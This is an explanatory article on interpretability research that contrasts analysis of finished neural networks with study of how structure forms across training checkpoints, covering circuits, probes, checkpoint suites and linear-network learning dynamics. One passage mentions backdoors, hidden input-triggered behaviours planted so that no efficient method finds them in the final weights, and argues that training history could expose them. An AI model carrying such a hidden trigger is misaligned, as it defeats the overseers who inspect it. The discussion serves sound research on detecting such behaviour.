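# Static and developmental interpretability: studying a trained neural network as it stands or as it forms during training

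## Trained networks, checkpoints and the parts researchers study

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Engineers choose how a network learns but do not write down what it learns, and training produces a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that most research treats the trained model as static. In this approach, called static interpretability, researchers take one finished network and ask what its parts represent and which of them produce a given behaviour. Developmental interpretability is the study of how that internal structure forms, changes or disappears during training. Researchers examine copies of the network saved at many points along the way, or alter the training and see what changes.

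### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The Pythia language models, which appear often in this literature, have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. A trained network uses the same weights for every input to compute many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input.

Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9.

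Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the average loss down. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. This rule is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because each batch is only a sample of the data. Most developers use refinements of it that follow the same principle.

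Papers report the length of training in steps or in tokens, and the batch size lets readers convert between them. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so one step covered about 2.1 million tokens and the full run of 143,000 steps covered just under 300 billion.

Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the program shuffles the data. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights, which makes it harder to describe a single structure that a certain kind of training produces.

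### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models studied in this field are transformers. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested their models on unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which a competent model continues with "Mary".

To get there, a transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (six in the smallest model, 36 in the largest). Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it:

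vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every component adds to it, so the final vector is the sum of the original token's vector and the components' outputs, if we ignore some rescaling between layers. This lets researchers split a prediction into the contributions of individual parts.

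Attention heads move information between positions. At the final "to", a head scores each position up to that point, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted by those proportions, to the residual stream. A head that puts nearly all its weight on "Mary" can copy the name to the end of the sentence, and researchers call such heads name-mover heads. Tigges and colleagues also found heads in Pythia that suppress the wrong name, "John", which the sentence has already used twice. The smallest Pythia model has 48 attention heads in total and the largest has 1,440.

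The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. To measure how well a model handles the sentence above, Tigges and colleagues subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary".

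### Features, probes, ablations and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as a word being a colour or a passage being in French. Early work looked for features in single neurons. But one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers now usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues accept a candidate feature only if its activation predicts the presence of the concept and changing that activation changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would suggest. Even then, they warn, the direction may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

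A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations at one layer to predict a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains the information, but the model may not use it.

Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a component. The researcher switches the component off, or replaces its output with an average or with its output on another input, and sees what the model can no longer do.

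A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. The standard check on a proposed circuit is in effect to ablate everything outside it. To test a circuit for the John and Mary sentence, researchers run the sentence through the model, but on every connection outside the circuit they substitute activations from a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer there is "John". If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit is faithful. Tigges and colleagues searched among circuits containing up to 5% of the model's connections for the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. A faithful circuit can still omit parts the model uses for the task, and Tigges and colleagues say that nobody has a definitive way to check for this.

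### Checkpoints and the public suites

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can train probes, ablate components and search for circuits in a checkpoint just as they would in a finished model, though a circuit found for a task is generally meaningless if the checkpoint cannot yet do that task. Some developers also release the full training state, which includes what the optimiser needs to continue, so others can restart the run from the middle and change something.

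Outsiders can do this work only if a developer publishes the checkpoints, and most do not. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that chances to compare several runs of a large model are rarer still. Data and code are scarce too. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases. They did not count checkpoints, but they found that none of the 27 releases they class as open-weight gave access to the training code or to data that others could replicate, while all 14 open-source ones did. This split is partly a matter of definition, since access to code and data helped determine each model's category.

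Most public research uses a handful of model suites. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of BERT-Base, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Each version has a different random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training examples. Five of the runs also have 28 intermediate checkpoints each, 140 in all. The set is therefore better suited to studying how models vary between seeds than to pinpointing when a change happens during training.

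The Pythia suite made it practical to study when changes happen during the training of ordinary language models. Biderman and colleagues counted the checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each of the other suites they surveyed, and found two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. Pythia has 154 for every model: one at the random starting point, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps to the end. Its sixteen models come in eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Biderman and colleagues kept the order of the data the same across sizes and published a tool that reconstructs every batch. A researcher who notices a change between step 3,000 and step 4,000 can therefore look up which text the model was trained on in between.

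The spacing of checkpoints limits what researchers can see. In the experiments of Tigges and colleagues, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000 in Pythia. Only three or four of Pythia's 154 checkpoints fall in that range, and the closely spaced early ones stop at step 512. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which several model families acquire skills, using about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each run. Those checkpoints are enough to put skills in order but probably too far apart to show a single attention head forming.

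The original Pythia also had just one run per model and dataset. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 more runs, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across those seeds, with some exceptions.

OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is the other main family of models that researchers use, and its models are larger and more recent. One release covers only the beginning of training for a model with a billion parameters. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from that release, spaced a thousand steps apart and covering roughly the first 76 billion tokens. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 began to speak of publishing the whole "model flow", meaning the checkpoints, data and code from every stage. Stages matter because developers now change the mixture of text during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*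 (2026) uses checkpoints from three successive stages of Olmo 3's base training. The first stage lasts more than 1.4 million steps and the third fewer than 12,000.

Several new suites came out in the autumn of 2026. The closest to a successor to Pythia is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on November 30. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the new suite as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models. Olmicro has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them a thousand steps apart. The collection page, Ai2's *Olmicro*, also offers the full training states. Only a fifth of the layers use full attention, and the rest are recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text forward, so interpretability researchers cannot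 assume that what they know about attention heads will transfer.

The others vary in how much they include:

- Prelude 9B, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM, came out on December 2 with weights, checkpoints, logs and code. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the data for the main phase of training is public and the data for the final phase is still to come.
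- *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with open training data, its major intermediate checkpoints and separate checkpoints from the stages of post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.
- *SwaFlow* (2026) offers 386 full training states, along with the data order, for flow language models. These generate text by gradually refining noise, so they make it possible to ask which developmental findings are peculiar to next-token prediction.

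### History and the name

Researchers tracked networks through training well before language models became the main subject. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that a network can learn the strongest correlations in its data before the weaker ones. Raghu and colleagues in 2017 and Morcos and colleagues in 2018 compared a network's representations at different times in training to find when each layer stabilized. In 2019 Saphra and Lopez reported that language models develop representations of syntax before representations of meaning.

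The work that gave the field its current vocabulary usually studied a single finished model. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues launched the "Circuits" programme, which set out to explain image-recognition networks as features connected by understandable algorithms. Others extended the approach to language models, including Wang and colleagues, who found the well-known circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. Some work did follow models through training, including a 2022 study of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. But Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, nobody typically knows whether it also exists under a different seed or at an earlier training step.

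Two texts from 2023 turned interest in training into a research programme. Saphra argued in an essay that researchers can fully understand a model's internals only in light of how those internals developed. A few months later, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues published a research agenda called "developmental interpretability", by analogy with developmental biology. They proposed to find and classify sudden transitions in training using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models whose parameters are partly redundant. They acknowledged that the basic idea was not new and credited Saphra with proposing much the same idea.

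The name "developmental interpretability" then spread to studies unrelated to singular learning theory. In 2025 Hoogland tried to restrict it to work that describes real training through an idealised Bayesian learner, derives predictions and measurement tools from singular learning theory, and applies them to the real run. Under this definition, all other work that tracks structure through training, including circuit searches at successive checkpoints, is "interpretability-over-time", which Hoogland noted was older than the developmental interpretability agenda.

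Barez and colleagues also separate two orientations in their survey of November 2026, but they sort studies by purpose rather than by mathematics, as Hoogland does. Their "Developmental Interpretability" aims to explain how structure emerges, and it includes ordinary probing and circuit analysis across checkpoints as well as singular learning theory. Their "Interpretability Across Time" aims to predict what a model will become and to intervene before it gets there. Barez and colleagues therefore count a purely explanatory circuit search across checkpoints as developmental interpretability, although Hoogland does not.

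Here, "developmental interpretability" means any analysis of how internal structure forms, changes or disappears during training, whatever its mathematics or purpose. "SLT-based developmental interpretability" refers to the narrower programme of Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues.

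## What the final weights settle and what only the training history can

A researcher who finds the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary can ask what it computes now, why training produced it, whether it would survive more training, and whether another run would have produced it too. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues complain that interpretability research often claims to answer "why" questions but explains only why a model gave a certain output for a certain input. Explaining why the model developed that behaviour requires different evidence.

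| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| What does the model compute now? | The final weights, and experiments on the frozen model |
| Why did training produce this? | Runs in which someone changes the suspected cause, with checkpoints to narrow down the candidates |
| Will it persist under more training? | Continuing the run |
| Would other runs produce it? | More runs, with other seeds or other data |

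Checkpoints from a single run are mostly evidence about why training produced something, and even then they show only the order of events. Barez and colleagues also note that an algorithm can persist from one checkpoint to the next while different components come to implement it.

### How much the weights fix

Once training stops, a model's architecture and weights determine the probability it gives to every possible next token for a given input. Only the random draw that picks a token comes from outside the model. If someone copied the weights of a trained Pythia model into a network with the same architecture that had never processed any text, the copy would respond to every prompt and every ablation as the original does. A correct and complete account of the weights therefore omits nothing about a model's present behaviour, whatever its training history.

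This argument also applies to part of the question about persistence. The effect of further training depends on the model's current weights, the optimiser's stored values, the data still to come and future random choices. Earlier training influences that effect only through the weights and stored values it produced.

But the argument gives researchers no method for finding the correct account. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and ablations, and several descriptions may fit the results. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a forum post, notes that someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, that no efficient method can detect in the finished model. The post argues that if ordinary training ever built something like that, researchers could find it only by examining how it formed. It is far from clear that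 ordinary training would, since the known constructions are deliberate. But they show that the weights can determine a behaviour without anyone being able to read it from them.

The training history is therefore useful and unusually good evidence, even for someone who cares only about the finished model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, because the update rule is explicit and researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. They see the complexity of the process as the obstacle to understanding it.

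### Saphra's evolutionary argument

Naomi Saphra made the best-known case for studying models during training in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that look only at a model's final state. She writes that for centuries Europeans saw a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest as a gracious host. They could see the egg, but without some account of how the cuckoo's habits evolved, it was hard to recognise that the bird was being tricked.

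Saphra thinks many explanations of language models are just-so stories of this kind. A researcher notices a tidy pattern, such as attention that follows grammar, and supposes that the model relies on it. The usual test is to intervene on the pattern and see what breaks. Saphra doubts this test, partly because researchers can often make only slight changes to specific units, which may miss interactions between features. The changes also push the model into unfamiliar states, where it may behave erratically for reasons largely unrelated to how it normally works. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, she imagined a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French. The neuron might handle French, or it might just interact strongly with the rest of the model.

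A structure might also exist for other reasons familiar from evolutionary biology. It may be a vestige, like the human tailbone. In neural networks, the standard example is image-classifying neurons that respond to a single class. It may depend on something that came earlier, as a complex eye depends on light sensing. It may have won or lost a competition, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell comes to rely less on its sight. Or it may be a side effect that never did anything, which is how Saphra describes junk DNA. She expects leftovers in language models because early and late training differ so much. Early on, the models behave like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, and they learn richer linguistic patterns later.

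Some of these are easier than others to detect from the final weights. Those weights determine whether a structure does anything now, so careful ablation should in principle reveal both vestiges and side effects, although it cannot tell one from the other. Dependence and competition are harder to detect. If a model needed one structure to build a second and then lost the first, the finished model contains only the second, and ablation cannot reveal the first.

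Saphra's longest example is about whether language models process sentences hierarchically. Some researchers have argued that they do, because words that are close on a syntax tree have similar representations. But such words also tend to occur together. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", the representations of "football" and "match" might be similar only because the pair is common. Saphra finds the hierarchical reading more credible for some models because they learn local relations first, and learn long-distance ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This is good evidence about what kind of solution training favours, but weaker evidence about what a particular model does with a particular sentence, which someone would still have to test.

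Her other example is a claim that does need checkpoints. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that the runs had entered separate basins, or low-lying regions of the loss. But nobody could rule out from the final models that one cluster was an earlier stage on the way to the other, and that some runs were slow. When the team looked at several checkpoints, they found that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on. Some models did move to the better cluster, so the basins trapped many runs but not all.

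Saphra grants that researchers can establish a good deal from a finished model, such as that certain neurons respond to a certain property or that some kind of information remains accessible inside it. She points out that people knew eyes see long before anyone had a theory of evolution, though they also thought the brain cooled the body. She also says that observing training is not enough to support causal claims. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment, and claims based on training dynamics may need similar experiments. She proposes running the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints as well as the last one. She says this adds very little overhead, which is true only for models whose developers have released checkpoints.

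### Origin and present function

The opposite mistake is to infer what a structure does from how it arose. Barez and colleagues describe some attention heads that begin as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and later become function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Someone who named such a head for what it did early in training would misdescribe the finished model, and would have to experiment on the later weights to discover the error.

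Timing can mislead in a similar way. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for a function, the two might be expected to arise together. A structure that appears long after the function it supposedly explains is therefore a poor candidate. But Barez and colleagues report that several kinds of specialised head can appear within the same stretch of training, so timing may leave more than one candidate. A match in timing is also evidence about the model when the function appeared, and the model may have changed since.

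### Predict, intervene, design

In 2026, Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, turned the argument into a research programme. They criticise the habit of repairing a model after training without asking how the fault arose. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model.

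The position paper proposes judging progress by three abilities. The first is predicting a property of a model before its training run finishes, and ideally before it starts. The second is intervening, which means recognising that a run is heading towards a bad result and redirecting it. The third is designing a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. Researchers can predict the overall loss well, but they mostly cannot design training to produce even simple properties. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to depict women in each profession in the proportions given by official employment statistics. Matching the training images to those statistics is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves this.

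They caution that these abilities are signs of understanding but do not amount to it. Someone might predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trying enough of them, without knowing why either works.

The paper also answers four opposing views:

- Some engineers hold that experiments, benchmarks and repairs are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that this works but say the gains are fragile, because success at one scale gives limited guidance about the next.
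- Sceptics about theory think that networks are too complex, or training too random, for any useful theory. The reply is that partial theories already make useful predictions, and that genetics and thermodynamics deal with random processes statistically.
- Others want to automate research and do not mind if people cannot follow the results. Biderman and colleagues answer that this would produce better models faster without making their failures any easier to understand.
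- In AI safety, many people give priority to repairs after training because deployment will not wait. Biderman and colleagues grant that such repairs are often necessary, and want to supplement them with methods that stop the problem from arising.

The last reply is the most persuasive, mainly because its claim is the most modest. The answer to the engineers depends on whether a science of training would generalise better than trial and error, and the paper gives only a few areas, such as memorisation, where such a science has begun to do so. None of the four opponents argues that the weights fix behaviour. They doubt that anyone needs a theory of training. A defender of static interpretability can agree that such a theory would be valuable but say that it answers a different question.

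### A network whose training has an exact solution

One kind of network is simple enough for both sides of this dispute to be checked with algebra. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, is the paper usually dated 2014 that showed stronger correlations being learned first. Its subject is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another and does nothing else. With two layers, the first matrix turns the input x into a hidden representation h, and the second turns h into the output:

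h = W1x, output = W2h = W2W1x

A single matrix could replace the two layers, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli give the derivation in the *Supplementary Information* to a later paper. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that learning is gradual, and that the weights start small. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, then splits the task into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output and has a strength s, which measures how strongly the data connect the two. In one of their simulations, four items share a feature, each half shares another, and each item has one of its own. The strengths of the modes are in the ratio √7 to √3 to 1 to 1. The strongest mode represents what all the items have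 in common, the next separates the two halves, and the last two separate individual items.

Let c be the strength with which the first layer carries a mode and d the strength in the second layer. The network as a whole carries the mode with strength a = cd, and training ends when a reaches s. Gradient descent changes the two layers as follows:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)
τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here τ sets the time scale and is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the strength of the other, so when both are weak, neither makes much progress. If the weights start small, c and d are roughly equal, and the equations combine into one:

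τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. While a is small it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and as it approaches s it levels off. Starting from a₀, the network has half learned the mode at

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

Take a task with two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, and let both start at a = 0.001.

| Mode strength | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
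| 3 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

When the network has half learned the strong mode, the weak one has reached only about 1.4% of its final strength. The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps between a and s. It starts near 5, falls to about 0.5, stays near that value for a while and then falls to zero.

A one-layer network trained on the same data instead follows τ db/dt = s − b, so it has half learned both modes at about 0.69τ. It ends with exactly the same function, so nobody could tell from the function alone whether the network had learned in stages.

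### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus in the two-layer network occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but moving the weights in some direction would still lower the loss. One saddle point is where every weight is zero. Another is where the network has learned the strong mode completely and the weak one not at all. If the weights were exactly at either point, they would not change, even though the loss would be high.

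Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that training from very small weights always visits one saddle after another as the network adds modes. They proved this for the path between the first two saddles and supported the rest with numerical experiments. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a theorem covering the whole sequence for two-layer linear networks. As the starting weights shrink, the wait near each saddle grows logarithmically, while the move to the next saddle takes about the same time. In the example above, starting from a = 0.000001 instead of 0.001 delays the half-learned points to 2.49τ and 6.91τ, but the strong mode still takes 0.73τ to go from 10% to 90%, and the weak one 2.20τ.

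These results describe smooth training on all the data at once, but real training uses random batches, which add noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, included this noise in the equations. The network still learned the modes in order of strength, though each took longer. The noise along a mode peaked before the network had fully learned it, so the noise gives some indication of how far learning has progressed. Their derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and the modes do not mix, but the pattern held in experiments without those assumptions.

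It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear ones on particular data, and calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem. Barez and colleagues say the connection to attention heads specialising in realistic transformers is not yet fully established. A plateau followed by a drop in a language model's loss is therefore at most a reason to suspect a saddle.

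### One function, many hidden layers

The linear network also shows how little a function reveals about what lies inside. Take any invertible matrix G, multiply the first layer by it, and multiply the second layer by its inverse:

(W2G⁻¹)(GW1) = W2W1

The output is the same for every input, but the hidden representation has changed from h to Gh. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, a network trained from small weights could end with

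W1 = W2 = [√3, 0; 0, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Present the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hidden vectors are (√3, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so this network represents the two inputs as unrelated. Now let G = [1, 1; 0, 1]. The layers become

GW1 = [√3, 1; 0, 1] and W2G⁻¹ = [√3, −√3; 0, 1]

and their product is still [3, 0; 0, 1]. But the hidden vectors are now (√3, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A researcher comparing the hidden layers would conclude that the second network treats the inputs as similar, although both networks compute the same thing.

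Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a linear network in the shape of an elephant without changing its output. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping its predicted class for every image in the training set. Keeping the predicted classes is a looser condition than keeping the function, but they also found transformations that preserved the function exactly and scrambled the similarities between inputs.

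Ordinary training does not produce elephants, and the starting weights are part of the reason. It follows from the learning equations that gradual training leaves one quantity unchanged in a two-layer linear network:

D = W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. D measures the imbalance between the layers. If the weights start near zero, D starts near zero and stays there. For the first pair of matrices above, D is exactly zero. For the pair transformed by G, it is [1, 4; 4, −3], so training from tiny weights could never have arrived there. The only transformations that keep D at zero are rotations and reflections, which leave every angle and distance between hidden vectors as it was.

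Networks that start from large random weights have no such constraint. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found that two networks with small starting weights ended with different individual neurons but nearly identical patterns of similarity between inputs, while two with large starting weights learned the same function but ended with different patterns of similarity. Jacot and colleagues worked out the boundary between small and large starting weights for very wide networks. If the variance of the starting weights is w^(−γ), where w is the width, a network with γ above 1 starts near a saddle, and one with γ below 1 starts close to a solution and far from any saddle.

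A tidy hidden layer may have causes other than small starting weights. Braun and colleagues calculated which solutions are least affected by various kinds of noise. Neither input noise nor performance on new data favours one hidden layer over another. Noise in the weights does, because it causes more damage when the hidden activations and the second layer's weights are larger. In the example, the sum of their squares is 8 before the transformation and 12 after it. A training method that penalises large weights would favour the same compact solutions.

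### What can be read from the finished linear network

Someone with only the final matrices can recover everything about the present computation: the function, the two modes and their strengths, and the hidden vector for any input. They can also use the theory to recover some of the training history. If they know that the network learned gradually from small weights, they can infer that it learned the mode of strength 3 before the mode of strength 1. If they know there was no penalty on large weights, they can calculate D to find how unbalanced the layers were at the start.

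Researchers cannot recover how small the weights were at the start from the final weights alone, because runs starting from 0.001 and 0.000001 converge on the same solution. Without that starting size, they cannot work out how long the plateaus lasted. They also cannot tell why the hidden layer is compact. Small starting weights or a penalty on large weights would explain it, but someone could also have calculated the matrices and entered them directly.

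Whether the solution persists depends on noise in the training labels. Corlouer and colleagues found that each mode stays at its final strength when the labels contain no noise, but keeps fluctuating around that strength when they do. Other runs that start with small weights will reproduce the function and the similarities between inputs, but not the individual neurons. Runs that start with large weights will reproduce only the function.

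The same freedom makes checkpoints harder to compare. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the first hidden layer of a linear network, then let the network drift at random among solutions that all compute the same function. The probe soon failed, although the network's output on its task had not changed. When a probe works at one checkpoint and fails at the next, the coordinates of the representation may therefore have changed without any change in what the model can do.

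## Experiments on a single frozen model

Some static methods, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, describe a model's activations. Others, such as ablation, activation patching and circuit discovery, change the activations and measure the effect on the output, so they give better evidence that the model uses what the researcher has found.

### Describing activations

Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016 to 2019, when researchers tested whether they could read syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. For the sentence about John and Mary, a researcher could train a probe to read the repeated name from the activations at the final "to", but would have to remove that information to find out whether the model uses it to choose "Mary".

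A probe also requires someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without that guidance. It is a small second network that researchers train on the frozen model's activations, and it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation vector, z is a much longer list of feature strengths, σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training brings ĥ close to h while allowing only a few features to be active. Each column of W_dec is then the direction of one candidate feature. For example, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time.

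There are too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers usually give a language model the passages on which a feature is most active, ask for a description, and test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. A high score means that the description fits, but it isn't evidence that the studied model's output depends on the feature. To test that, researchers have to remove the feature from the activations, run the rest of the model, and check whether the output changes.

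### Changing activations

The crudest way to ablate a component is to set its output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of their inputs. The researchers instead replaced the component's output with its average over similar sentences. This removes whatever varies between sentences, such as the name a head is copying, and keeps what stays constant.

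Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, saves the activations from both, then repeats one run with a single activation swapped in from the other. If a corrupted activation makes the clean run lose the answer, the component was necessary for that answer, at least with everything else unchanged. If a clean activation repairs the corrupted run, the component's information was enough to restore the answer.

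### John and Mary in GPT-2 small

The best-known static analysis of a language model is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete a sentence with the name of the recipient. For example, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

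They scored each answer by the logit difference, which is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

logit("Mary") − logit("John") = ln [P("Mary") / P("John")]

Across 100,000 such sentences, the average was 3.56. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output. They patched each head's output along its direct routes to the logits only, using sentences with three unrelated names as the source of the replacements, and saw which heads changed the logit difference. Next they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They arrived at a three-step procedure:

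1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") pick up this record and steer the next heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested the individual steps. Passing a name through the part of a name-mover head that determines what it writes put that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The paper also separated the effect of the first "John"'s position from the effect of the name itself. Altering the position information from the early heads reduced the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less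 than 8% of that effect.

The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. With the other heads ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. However, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Their account therefore explains how the attention heads route the names, but not what the MLPs contribute.

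### Scoring edges automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Automated methods score every edge and keep the important ones.

Patching experiments need a corrupted prompt for each clean one. Tigges and colleagues used the version in which Mary gives the drink, which reverses the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as answers. In both designs, the prompts match up to the changed name, so patching can alter only the activations from that name onwards.

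Patching each edge separately would take tens of thousands of runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

where z_u is u's output on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted one, L is the negative of the logit difference, and ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. Suppose the outputs had only two entries, that corruption changed them by (0.5, −0.2), and that the gradient was (1.2, 0.5). The score would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.5.

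This is a straight-line estimate, and it fails if L is flat at the clean prompt but steep nearby. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, and five points were enough. Tigges and colleagues used this version and built circuits greedily from the edges with the highest absolute scores, which let them include edges that push towards the wrong name. They then used a binary search over circuit sizes to find the smallest circuit that met their 80% threshold.

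To test a candidate, the researcher runs the clean prompt and gives each component v the input

Σ [i_e z_u + (1 − i_e) z′_u]

where the sum covers all edges into v, and i_e is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. In this formula z_u is u's output in the patched run itself. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. The resulting percentage depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. For example, a model might have a logit difference of 3.56 and its circuit 2.85. If corruption makes the two names equally likely, b′ is 0 and the result is 80%. If corruption reverses the answer, b′ is about −3.56 and the result is 90%. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the paper also states the corrupted prompt and the formula.

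Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with one found by patching and still be less faithful, so overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness.

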